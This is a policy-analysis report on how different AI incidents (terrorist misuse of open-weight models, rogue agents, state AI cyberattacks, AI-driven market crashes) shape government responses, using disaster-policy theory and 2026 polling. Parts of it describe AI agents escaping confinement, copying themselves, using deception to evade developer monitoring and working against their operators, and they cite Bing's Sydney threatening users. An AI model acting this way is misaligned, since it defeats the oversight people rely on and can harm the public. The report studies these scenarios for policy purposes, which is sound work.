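# How the type of AI incident shapes the policy response it provokes

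## Four kinds of AI incident and the responses open to governments

An AI incident is an event in which the use or behaviour of an AI system causes harm or narrowly avoids causing it. Governments can respond by investigating, fining a company, ordering it to withdraw a product, restricting who may train or publish a model, or punishing a foreign state. Some proposals would also have countries build advanced AI together. What determines the response is an open question. The kind of incident may matter most, in which case governments would respond differently to a terrorist attack than to an AI system that escapes its operators. Or governments may do what they were already inclined to do, whatever the incident.

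The most common responses to the AI incidents that the press has covered so far are modest. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify the responses that news articles reported in 6,893 entries from three public databases. An investigation into the cause was the most frequent response in all three. Legal or regulatory action, which includes lawsuits, prosecutions and regulators' orders, appeared in 33.5 to 44.6 per cent of entries, depending on the database. In one such case, in 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data after a breach. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it after fixing several of the problems.

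These figures are weak evidence about more serious events. Each entry is based on a single news article, and the press covers lawsuits and fines more readily than fixes made inside a company. The classification also groups regulators' inquiries with export controls and licensing restrictions, so the totals do not show how often governments use the heavier measures or which incidents prompt them.

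### Four incidents and five features

This section compares four hypothetical incidents: terrorist misuse of an open-weight model, a rogue agent, a state-sponsored AI cyberattack, and a market crash driven by AI trading. They differ in who is to blame, whether anyone intended harm, who is harmed, how visible the AI's role is, and what a government can readily control.

A model's weights are the numerical parameters it learns in training. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the models, and nobody can withdraw them. Suppose a terrorist group downloads such a model, removes its safeguards and uses it to help make a pathogen. The group is to blame, but the public may also blame the developer, which may be foreign. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight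 models are Chinese.

The AI's part in such an attack could stay hidden. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an essay that favours halting frontier AI development and assesses which disasters would help bring that about, notes that the origin of COVID-19 is still unresolved. Establishing whether an AI model helped to design a germ would be harder still. If the model ran on a company's servers, the company might have records of the conversation, but it might also have deleted them or want to hide them. If terrorists ran a downloaded model on their own computers, no one else would have such records. The weights need to be controlled before publication because developers lose control of them afterwards, according to Khawam (2026) in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

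An AI agent is a system that carries out long tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser. A rogue agent takes harmful or unauthorised actions that nobody instructed it to take. The incident becomes a loss of control when the agent acts outside its authorised limits and its operators fail to restrain it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term more narrowly, only for cases in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and notes that experts disagree widely about how likely such cases are. Under that definition, a breakout that engineers end within hours is a rogue-agent incident but not a loss of control.

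Blame for a rogue agent falls on the company that built or ran it. No person meant harm, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) distinguishes accidents from adversarial cases, in which the system itself works to undermine human control. It recommends measures like circuit breakers for accidents and escalating measures for adversarial cases. A government can act on the laboratory and its chips, at least until the agent copies itself elsewhere. A sudden breakout would make the AI's role obvious, but the Institute for Security and Technology, in its *Q&A*, expects loss of control to develop gradually, which would make it easier to miss.

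In a state-sponsored AI cyberattack, a government, or a group working for one, uses AI to break into another country's networks. The harm is deliberate and a foreign state is responsible, but officials can say so only after attribution, the technical or political finding of who or what caused an incident. The use of AI can itself leave traces. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* cites a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, in which the speed of changes to the attackers' code suggested that they were using AI agents, and a 2025 campaign that Anthropic detected because the attackers were using its product. According to the essay, anger at a hostile state is likely to crowd out anger at AI. The targeted country's government controls its own networks and has some power over models that domestic companies host.

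In a crash driven by AI trading, programs at many firms sell in response to one another faster than people can step in. Perhaps no single firm is at fault. Everyone can see prices fall, but showing that AI caused the fall requires reconstructing the sequence of orders from trading records. Governments have an unusually good way to respond, since exchanges can stop trading. Such a crash might also qualify as a loss of control, because *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists groups of AI agents that interact too fast for human oversight among its accidental cases.

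| | Terrorist misuse of an open-weight model | Rogue agent | State-sponsored AI cyberattack | Crash driven by AI trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who is to blame?** | The terrorists, and arguably the developer that published the weights | The developer or operator | A foreign state, once attribution succeeds | Many trading firms, perhaps none of them clearly |
| **Did anyone intend harm?** | Yes | No person did | Yes | No, unless someone manipulated the market |
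| **Who suffers it?** | The public | Whoever the agent's actions reach, including other companies | Public bodies, companies and people who depend on their services | Investors and savers, then the wider economy |
| **How visible is the AI's part?** | Possibly not at all | Obvious in a sudden breakout, less so in a gradual one | Often detectable, but the foreign state draws the attention | The crash is obvious; the AI's part takes months of analysis |
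| **What can a government readily control?** | Weights before publication, and chips | The laboratory and its chips | Its own networks, and models hosted at home | Exchanges |

The comparison has to hold severity roughly constant to isolate the effect of incident type. A pandemic that killed a million people would bring a different response from a brief fall in the stock market, whatever had caused them. Each of the four incidents should therefore be bad enough to do serious national harm and lead the news for weeks, but not so bad that the government stops working. The match is only approximate because there is no agreed way to compare deaths with financial losses.

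Real events will not fit neatly into the table's columns either. A state can attack with an open-weight model, a terrorist can release an agent on purpose, and a rogue agent that breaks into a network can look like a foreign hacker. The classification of an incident can also change as facts come in, as it did for the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The political response may depend more on what type of incident people believe it is at the time than on its true type. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* requires only that the public believe AI caused a disaster, whether or not it did.

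Legislators do not always separate the types of incident. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, uses the single term "adverse AI incidents" for loss of control, weaponisation by foreign adversaries and threats to critical infrastructure, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### The responses, from sector rules to shared control

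Most of the responses fall on a rough scale of how much control over AI they shift from companies to a government, and then from one government to several.

Sector rules are at the low end of the range of responses. They apply to the industry where the harm occurred and do not regulate AI development. For example, exchanges pause trading when prices fall too far, DNA manufacturers screen orders for dangerous sequences, and grid operators install fail-safes. Governments can adopt such rules without defining a dangerous model, but they need regulators who know the industry, which most rich countries already have.

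The next responses are incident reporting rules, which oblige developers to tell an authority when something goes wrong, and audits, which let outsiders check developers' safety practices. What developers must report depends on how the rules define an incident. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, must report. Two members of the US House released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, explains that the draft's definition does not require actual harm, but omits cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's monitoring. A rogue agent could therefore trigger a report under one definition but not the other.

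Audits also need staff and money. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, a summary of the same draft from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes a federal centre that would license private verifiers, with a budget of $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The heavier duties would fall on developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

An open-weights ban forbids developers from publishing the weights of models above some threshold. The government has to set the threshold, test models against it before release, and have legal power over the developer. A bill can also restrict open weights without mentioning a ban. For example, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system, so any condition it puts on deployment also covers publication. American courts might object to such restrictions on free-speech grounds.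 In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing regime should include free-speech protections either way. A ban also does not affect copies people have already downloaded or bind foreign developers. Khawam thinks export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints.

Compute licensing requires a developer to get government permission before it uses more than a set amount of computing power for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) explains that chips are convenient to regulate because advanced training takes many of them, large numbers are easy to detect and count, and the supply chain is concentrated. A licensing authority would need to know where the large clusters are and check what their owners do with them. Barnett and Scher, who work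 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and want an international halt, warn that regulating chips may become less effective. Better algorithms could reduce the computing power that dangerous AI requires, developers could spread their work over many sites, and more countries could learn to make the chips.

In a training halt, developers stop training new models, either by choice or because a government requires it. Barnett and Scher distinguish a pause of months or years from a moratorium that could last decades, and they want governments to build the legal and technical means for both in advance. They argue that a US-only pause might be enough for a while if the United States had a large lead, but that with a small lead it would have to include China. Governments would then need inspectors, a list of prohibited activities and an agreed response to violations.

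Several American proposals stop well short of that and target individual models, so an order can take one model out of use without stopping anyone from training the next. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to take emergency action against a system that could cause catastrophic harm, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article reproduced by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that includes a power to block releases. The outline of the SAFE AI Act, a House bill, also includes emergency authority to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For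 Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Sanctions and retaliation are hard to place on the scale because they target a foreign state rather than a country's own AI companies. Sanctions freeze assets or cut off trade. Retaliation can range from expelling diplomats to launching a cyberattack. Both need an attribution that allies will accept and a target with something to lose, which rules out a rogue agent. The extreme case is what Barnett and Scher call the threat of sabotage, in which rival powers hold back one another's AI projects by threatening to damage them.

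At the top of the scale, states share control. In joint development, several countries build a model or a research facility together and keep their own programmes. Pooling goes further by placing several states' frontier AI development under joint control, at most merging it into a single project. Barnett and Scher mention CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, as one possible template for AI research after a halt, but leave most of the details for later. Members of a pooled project would have to agree on who runs it, protect its model weights from theft, and check that no member has a secret programme at home.

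A government that nationalises its AI companies gains control without sharing it, and may do so to race ahead of other countries. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the 2025 US bill asks for recommendations on overseeing advanced AI, which can range from technical standards and licensing to nationalisation.

### The type of incident or existing politics

One hypothesis is that the type of incident determines the response, because governments act against whoever is to blame, using whatever they can control, and both of these differ across the four kinds of incident. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) argues that loss of control and misuse need different measures because loss of control arises within the AI system while misuse comes from outside it. That argument is about what governments should do, and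 a government under pressure may do something else.

The rival hypothesis is that existing politics determines the response, through prior worries, the proposals already in circulation and the influence of industry. An incident would then be at most a focusing event, a sudden and harmful event that draws public and official attention to a problem. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, takes this view of a future AI disaster, arguing that if people did respond by stopping the race to superintelligence, they would probably do so because they had already begun to worry about it.

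American politics in 2026 offers some support for the rival view. According to LawAI, Trahan, a co-author of the Great American AI Act, wrote that the announcement of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to support the act, though the announcement was not itself an attack. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites unnamed people with knowledge of the negotiations who say that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic largely motivated a bipartisan Senate safety bill. Concern over recent cyber incidents was also growing. When the Trump administration considered limits on open-weight models in July, the case for acting against Chinese models mixed national security with fear of China and was nearly identical to the earlier case for banning TikTok, according to Masnick (2026).

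A bill's timing does not alone show that an incident prompted it. Two House bills appeared on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped confinement. One, the AI Kill Switch Act, fits that incident closely. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* reports that the other, the FRONTIER Act, took its contents from the Great American AI Act, which had already been public for seven weeks.

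A better test would compare two equally severe incidents of different types in the same country, close together in time. If the type of incident determines the response, a terrorist attack and a market crash should lead to different measures. If existing politics determines it, legislators should propose the same bills after either one. Both hypotheses could be partly right, with politics determining which measures are available and the type of incident determining which of them a government picks.

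## What theory and comparative studies of disasters predict

Political science research on how disasters change policy supports parts of both hypotheses. John Kingdon's theory explains why governments often respond to a disaster with proposals that existed before it, and Deborah Stone's explains why it matters whom people blame.

### Streams, windows and focusing events

Kingdon built his theory from interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland, 2019) describes the theory's three streams, which run largely independently. The problem stream contains the conditions that people want the government to deal with. The policy stream contains the solutions that officials, researchers and lobbyists have worked out, sometimes long before anyone needs them. The politics stream is the political climate, including the public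 mood and who holds office.

A policy window opens when someone can join a problem to an available solution while the political climate favours it. For a short time, a stalled proposal can pass. Kingdon called the people who make this connection policy entrepreneurs. They may be legislators, officials or campaigners, and they usually have a preferred solution before there is an event to attach it to.

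A policy window can open because a statistic such as the unemployment rate gets worse, or because of a focusing event. Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for disasters but also for symbols that catch on and for a policymaker's own experiences. Thomas Birkland narrowed it to events that happen at a particular time and place. He defines a potential focusing event as one that is rare, causes harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or community, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at the same time. He calls it "potential" because researchers can tell how much attention an event drew only by observing what followed, which he did over a period of about two years.

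When officials and the public learn of an AI incident at the same time, nobody has a head start in playing it down. A market crash meets this condition. A rogue agent inside a laboratory may not, because the company learns of it first and can choose how to describe it. Officials may also know about a cyberattack for months before the public does. A terrorist attack with a pathogen would immediately be a focusing event for terrorism, but it would become one for AI only once investigators had found that a model played a part in it.

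Harm draws more attention when it is concentrated in one place or repeated within a short time. Air crashes get more attention than road accidents, although flying is safer, because many people die at once. Repetition matters because a second event soon after the first suggests a trend, when the first alone can look like a fluke. In Kingdon's interviews, transport experts mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a crash in Chicago in 1979.

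Birkland originally thought that a focusing event would show people what had gone wrong and so narrow the debate to a few remedies, but he now considers that view incomplete. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 carried weapons through airport checkpoints and forced their way into cockpits that did not lock. Congress addressed screening and cockpit doors, but policy entrepreneurs also used the attacks to promote other aviation measures they already wanted, such as bomb detectors and tighter controls on airport workers. The USA Patriot Act, which expanded powers of investigation and prosecution, consisted largely of measures the political right already wanted. Congress passed it before the creation of the commission that investigated the attacks.

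School shootings led to a different mismatch between the causes people blamed and the laws Congress passed. After the 1999 Columbine shooting, politicians and the press blamed guns, video games, parents and underfunded school programmes. According to Birkland, Congress eventually passed laws that imposed harsher penalties and paid for school security and violence prevention. Congress has little power over the content of entertainment, and local governments run the schools. Its limited powers therefore restricted the response, even though people disagreed widely about the cause.

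### Causal stories and the four incidents

Stone studied the explanations that people give for a problem, which she calls causal stories. *Developing Causal Stories*, a section of an open textbook, lists four kinds:

- **Accidental:** the harm comes from nature, fate or luck, as in a hurricane, and nobody is at fault.
- **Intentional:** someone knowingly caused the harm, as when a company chooses profit over controlling its pollution.
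- **Inadvertent:** people acted on purpose but did not intend the harm. Negligence belongs here.
- **Mechanical:** the harm comes through a machine, or through people who carry out someone else's design without exercising their own will.

Each story supports a different remedy: relief and better preparation for an accident, punishment for intentional harm, and regulation or compensation for negligence. People therefore compete to have their story accepted. A company will usually prefer that an incident be seen as an accident rather than as negligence, while its critics will look for evidence that it ignored a warning.

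Together, the three theories predict the response to each incident, assuming the incidents are about equally severe. Terrorist misuse of an open-weight model would produce an intentional story, with the terrorists to blame. Security agencies would have proposals ready, as they did in 2001, so the earliest laws would probably bring heavier penalties, more surveillance and tighter controls on dangerous biological materials. Dread of a man-made disease would add to the pressure for these laws. Restricting open weights would require a second story, that the developer was negligent in publishing a model whose safeguards anyone could remove. That story would influence legislation only if investigators established the AI's role while the policy window was open. If the developer were Chinese, American politicians could blame a rival country, and a ban on foreign models might pass more easily than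 a general ban.

If an AI agent went rogue, its developer would say that engineers had fixed the fault, and critics would say that the company had been negligent. If the critics prevailed, the likely responses would be incident reporting, audits and emergency shutdown powers, all of which American legislators have already drafted. Training would be halted only if people blamed the technology as well as the company. Stone's categories do not fit a rogue agent well. Her mechanical story covers machines that act as someone designed them to, but an agent that worked against its operators would look more like a villain. People who saw it that way might not be satisfied with better safety practices at one laboratory.

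A state-sponsored cyberattack gives the public someone abroad to blame. The theories predict that once the government has attributed the attack, it will impose sanctions, retaliate and spend more on network defence. Restrictions on domestic AI companies would be unlikely, and the companies could argue that the country needs them to keep up with the attacker.

If AI trading caused a market crash, the trading firms could call it an accident because nobody planned it, while critics could say the firms should have tested how their programs would react to one another. Financial regulators already have authority over exchanges, so the predicted response is an inquiry followed by new rules for the financial sector. Legislators would have little reason to regulate AI developers unless many of the firms had relied on the same model.

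These predictions are weakest when a proposal has strong sponsors and could fit several events. For example, a compute licensing bill that had already been drafted could pass after any of the four incidents if its supporters persuaded enough people that the event showed it was needed. In that case, Kingdon's theory would support the rival hypothesis.

### What comparisons of disasters have found

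In *After Disaster* (1997), Birkland compared the politics of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He recorded each event's size, such as deaths or property damage, and its scope, meaning how many people it might affect. He then measured how much the issue grew on the political agenda. The method measured attention well but did not examine what people said about the events, a gap he later acknowledged.

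His comparison of congressional testimony does show that the kind of harm affects who joins the debate. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, environmental groups testified more often than before and named specific spills. Oil companies testified less and discussed spills in general terms. The nuclear industry was far more willing to testify after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which left no visible damage comparable to oil-covered birds. The industry could also argue that the reactor's backup systems had worked. An AI company could make the same argument if its engineers stopped a rogue agent in time.

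The book *Policy Shock* (2017) examined oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises through ten historical case studies from the United States, Europe and Japan. In its introduction, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues start from the 2008 financial crisis, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, and ask how regulation changes after a crisis, rather than whether it does.

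Two of the editors had set out the project's framework at a 2014 conference. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014) lists possible responses, including replacing officials, collecting more information, tightening standards, raising penalties, reorganising agencies and funding research into new technology. In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, Balleisen (2014) distinguished significant changes from cosmetic ones. A significant change is more likely if the government had already invested in reforms that opponents blocked, the harm was severe, the victims and villains were clear, and similar events followed one another. People must also see the crisis as relevant to them, which depends on shared technology and institutions as well as distance.

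Balleisen also found that the process often takes a decade or more, because governments need time to establish causes and to write and apply rules. This complicates any test of the two hypotheses, because measures passed in the first few months may draw on proposals that were already prepared, while later ones may reflect what investigators learned.

The choice of cases limits what *Policy Shock* can show. In the concluding chapter, *Recalibrating risk*, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) explain that they studied cases in which regulatory change typically followed. They note that some crises, perhaps including American mass shootings and Hurricane Katrina, produce no significant reform, and that some reforms, such as the acid rain programme in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments, happen without a crisis.

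A sample of famous disasters that led to reform cannot be used to estimate how often disasters lead to reform, and it can mislead about why they do. If every disaster in the sample had a clear villain and ended in new rules, the presence of a villain would seem to have caused the rules. Testing that would require disasters that had a villain but changed nothing. Choosing famous disasters makes the problem worse, because some are remembered partly for the laws that followed them. Comparisons of how the responses differed are less vulnerable, but they still omit the responses to forgotten disasters.

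*Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (Kahn, 2007) used a stricter design, though it too relied on famous events. It covers 380 environmental votes in the US House of Representatives between 1973 and 2002. Fifteen were on bills tied to five disasters: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the *Exxon Valdez* spill, the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, and the chemical leak at Bhopal in India. Kahn compared how the same representatives voted on these bills and on unrelated environmental bills in the same year. They were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the pro-environment side on the disaster bills.

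Kahn attributes the lower average support for disaster bills to committed environmentalists proposing more ambitious bills after disasters. Sponsors of disaster bills took the pro-environment side in 72.7 per cent of their votes overall, compared with 56.9 per cent for sponsors of other bills. Support also varied by event, rising for bills tied to Love Canal and Bhopal. Some disaster bills still passed easily, such as the oil-spill liability bill that the House approved by 375 votes to 5 after the *Exxon Valdez* spill. If AI incidents have similar effects, a disaster could bring far-reaching bills to a vote without making most legislators more willing to support them.

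The broadest evidence against the idea that disasters cause reform comes from natural hazards. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covered 85 countries that were not selected for having had a famous disaster. It compared the number and severity of floods, storms and other hazards in 2007–2011 with later changes in each country's disaster policies, measured by governments' own scores, from 1 to 5, for their progress on 22 activities. Neither the number of events nor the deaths, economic losses and number of people affected were associated with better policy, and the weak relationship that did appear was negative.

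Governments may rate themselves too highly in such scores, and a five-point scale can miss a major law. Natural hazards are also easy to describe as accidents, with no company or foreign state to punish. The result is therefore good evidence that severity alone does not produce reform, but poor evidence about incidents with a clear culprit. Countries with similar exposure also differed greatly, which suggests that domestic politics mattered.

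### When disasters lead to agreements between states

An international agreement needs several governments to want the same thing at once. Warning shots, which are incidents that show a larger danger while there is still time to act on it, have a mixed record of producing such agreements. Three Mile Island did no harm abroad and led to no treaty, whereas Chernobyl spread fallout across borders and led to two conventions within five months.

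The treaty that protects the ozone layer depended on years of preparation. Scientists proposed in 1974 that chemicals called CFCs were destroying ozone, and manufacturers resisted regulation for about a decade. After researchers reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol within two years. The UN Environment Programme had already built a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes.

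COVID-19 did far more harm, but governments disputed the origin of the virus, and rivalry between the United States and China made cooperation harder. The World Health Organization's members took more than three years to negotiate the pandemic agreement they adopted in 2025. The United States did not take part, and the agreement has no direct means of enforcement.

In these cases, governments agreed more easily when the harm crossed borders, the cause was clear, a trusted institution could bring them together, a solution was available and the main powers had compatible interests. Because the cases are well known, these conditions are a rough checklist, not a tested rule. The four AI incidents would meet different conditions. A crash could spread through markets worldwide, and financial regulators already negotiate international standards such as the Basel III rules for banks, adopted after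 the 2008 crisis. A rogue agent could threaten several countries at once, but no international body has comparable authority over advanced AI. After a cyberattack, identifying the culprit could make agreement harder, because it may be a country whose cooperation is needed.

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows why two states might develop advanced AI together rather than separately. Each believes that separate development carries a 20 per cent chance of a disaster in which it would lose 100, an expected loss of 20. Joint development cuts the chance to 5 per cent and the expected loss to 5, so each state gains 15. But each must give up its hope of getting ahead of the other, which it values at 10. That leaves each with a net gain of 5, so both should choose joint development.

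Now suppose one state attributes a serious cyberattack to the other. It expects its partner to cheat, perhaps by stealing the joint project's work or running a secret programme, and puts the expected cost at 12. Pooling now gains 15 and costs 22, a net loss of 7. In general, a state gains from pooling only if

*reduction in expected loss > value of the lead + expected cost of cheating.*

With these numbers, pooling fails once the expected loss from cheating exceeds 5. Inspections could reduce that loss, and a frightening accident could raise the expected gain from pooling. If an accident involving a rogue agent convinced the same state that separate development carried a 30 per cent chance of disaster, the gain from pooling would be 25 and the loss 22, so pooling would be worthwhile despite the fear of cheating. The state would break even if it put the chance of disaster at 27 per cent.

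The result depends heavily on what each state believes, which the arithmetic leaves out. Both states may expect to win the lead, although only one can. To agree to a joint project, each must also believe that a disaster would harm it wherever it began and that the project would be safer. A market crash might not change any of these beliefs, because it may not reveal anything about the danger of training more capable models. Terrorist misuse might make shared safeguards more valuable without making a joint laboratory necessary.

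### The dispute over whether warning shots work

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risk expect a smaller disaster to win support for strict rules. Sceptics reply that an event becomes a warning only when people interpret it as one. If nobody was seriously hurt, people can conclude that the danger was exaggerated or that the safeguards worked. Defining a "warning shot" as an event that convinces people of a danger is circular, because it doesn't explain why the event would convince them.

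A developer can also patch the fault before the public has understood it. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users. Microsoft adjusted it, and many people treated the episode as a joke. Sceptics fear that repeated minor failures will make strange behaviour seem normal. A similar pattern occurs in industrial accidents, where staff grow used to small deviations because nothing terrible has happened yet.

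People could mistake the cause of even a deadly event. In one hypothetical case, an AI system that controls intensive-care equipment decides that costs and suffering would be lower if the patients died. Hospitals might at first blame a power cut, a faulty update or sabotage. By the time investigators found the cause, much of the public might have lost interest or settled on another explanation. Identifying the cause correctly would not settle what to do about it either, as the American backlash against vaccines after COVID-19 illustrates.

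A warning shot can help without convincing everyone. Governments find it hard to justify costly rules against a danger that nobody has seen. After an incident, supporters can present the same rules as a response to a demonstrated failure, which opens proposals such as deployment restrictions or compulsory oversight to discussion. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had some of this effect, though it was not a disaster. Legislators amended the EU's draft AI Act and several countries set up AI safety institutes, but the first international summit on AI safety, held in Britain in 2023, produced only a non-binding declaration.

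Some advocates of stopping advanced AI think the comparison with past disasters is mistaken. They argue that an oil spill rarely threatens the politicians who regulate oil, whereas an AI catastrophe could kill them. Politicians who believed this might act before any disaster, as governments took nuclear weapons seriously before the first test. Critics of this argument doubt that abstract reasoning can convince politicians of the danger, because many people change their minds only after a vivid event.

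Evidence from Congress better supports the claim that disasters get proposals discussed than the claim that they automatically lead to reform. Kahn found that the number of congressional hearings on nuclear accidents and oil spills rose sharply in the years when those disasters happened, but the attention did not last. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in hearings during the Congress of 1979–1980 and three times in the Congress that began in 1987. Supporters of new rules therefore need an explanation and a workable proposal ready before an incident, while opponents can often gain by slowing the debate until attention turns from the harm to the cost of preventing it.

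## Surveys, forecasts and crisis exercises

Disasters that do similar damage can alarm the public to very different degrees. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues began studying why in the 1970s. More recent surveys, forecasts and crisis exercises cover AI directly, but they record what people think or expect to do, and governments may act differently.

### Dread and unfamiliarity

Slovic's team asked people to rate dozens of hazards, including pesticides, handguns and nuclear power, on different scales. The scales included whether people choose to run the risk, whether they can control it, how new it is, how well scientists understand it and whether it kills many people at once. Many of the ratings overlapped. For example, hazards rated as involuntary were usually rated as uncontrollable too. The researchers therefore used factor analysis, a statistical method that reduces many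 overlapping ratings to a few underlying dimensions. Two dimensions captured most of the differences between hazards.

In 1987, Slovic mapped 81 hazards on two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. People dread a risk when they see it as uncontrollable, catastrophic and involuntary, whatever its statistical size. A hazard is unfamiliar when it is new, its effects are invisible or delayed, and scientists do not understand it well. Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both dimensions and bicycles low on both. Dread mattered more for policy, because the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk followed the expected number of deaths more closely.

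A small accident in an unfamiliar technology can alarm people more than a larger one in a familiar technology because it changes what they expect to happen next. Suppose a railway has had 100 serious accidents and a new technology has had one, over the same number of years. Another railway accident raises the estimated accident rate by 1 per cent, but a second accident with the new technology doubles it. Few people do this calculation, but a train crash rarely changes their view of trains, whereas a minor reactor fault can make them think that the operators do not understand the reactor and that something worse may follow. The Fukushima accident alarmed people in countries far from Japan.

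The four AI incidents would probably differ on both dimensions:

| | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|
| **Terrorist misuse of an open-weight model** | High: nobody chooses exposure to a pathogen, and it could kill many people | Mixed: people know about disease and terrorism, but not about germs designed with AI |
| **Rogue agent** | High if it reaches power stations or weapons, low if it only copies files | The highest of the four |
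| **State-sponsored AI cyberattack** | Moderate, and higher if hospitals or water supplies fail | Fairly low: people have heard about hackers for decades |
| **Crash driven by AI trading** | Low to moderate: people lose money, not lives | Moderate: crashes are familiar, but trading programs are not |

Slovic's team did not rate any of these incidents, so all the placements are inferences. A few have some support from hazards the team did rate. For example, nerve gas accidents scored high on dread, and DNA technology scored high on unfamiliarity. The placements of the cyberattack and the market crash have no such support.

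If the placements are right, a rogue agent could prompt demands for strict rules after doing little damage, while a market crash would have to do much more damage to have the same effect. Unfamiliarity can fade, though, if minor failures happen often enough to seem normal.

### Concern, support for rules and votes

In a September 2026 poll, 64 per cent of American adults thought that AI in the United States was developing too fast, and 8 per cent thought too slowly. The share who answered "too fast" was 76 per cent among Democrats and 54 per cent among Republicans. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

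In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, 38 per cent of respondents were very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Some of that 73 per cent may not expect a catastrophe, because people can worry about something they think unlikely. Headlines can obscure the difference between concern and expectation. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) apparently covered the same poll on the same day, but the second reported that about two-thirds of respondents warned of a "moderate risk".

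Polls from before and after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 show no clear jump in concern. In February, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent in early May, and AP-NORC found 64 per cent in September, between the two earlier figures. The answer options also affect the comparison, since 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while almost everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose one of the three speeds offered. Leaving out the unsure raises Pew's figure to 75 per cent, which would suggest that concern had fallen by September.

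Quinnipiac's own polls allow a better comparison. In March, 55 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, the share was 53 per cent. The larger change came before the breach, when the share rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026.

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll taken between 18 and 21 September, suggests the opposite. But a rise in concern in September could have had other causes. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even the leaders of frontier AI companies were calling for a slowdown.

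In the closest comparison of culprits, Quinnipiac also asked whether people were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose agents, even though the poll followed well-publicised warnings about rogue agents. The public might therefore be more receptive to a policy response when a person has used AI to cause harm. However, "humans" could mean terrorists, foreign governments or company executives, and Quinnipiac did not ask what the government should do about any of them.

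A survey experiment would test the effect of the culprit directly by describing the same incident to everyone, varying only the culprit at random, and asking which measures people supported. None of these polls did that. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could soon be used in dangerous ways, and gave weapons development and the blackmail of users as examples. Sixty-three per cent answered yes, but because the question combined several dangers, it is unclear which they had in mind.

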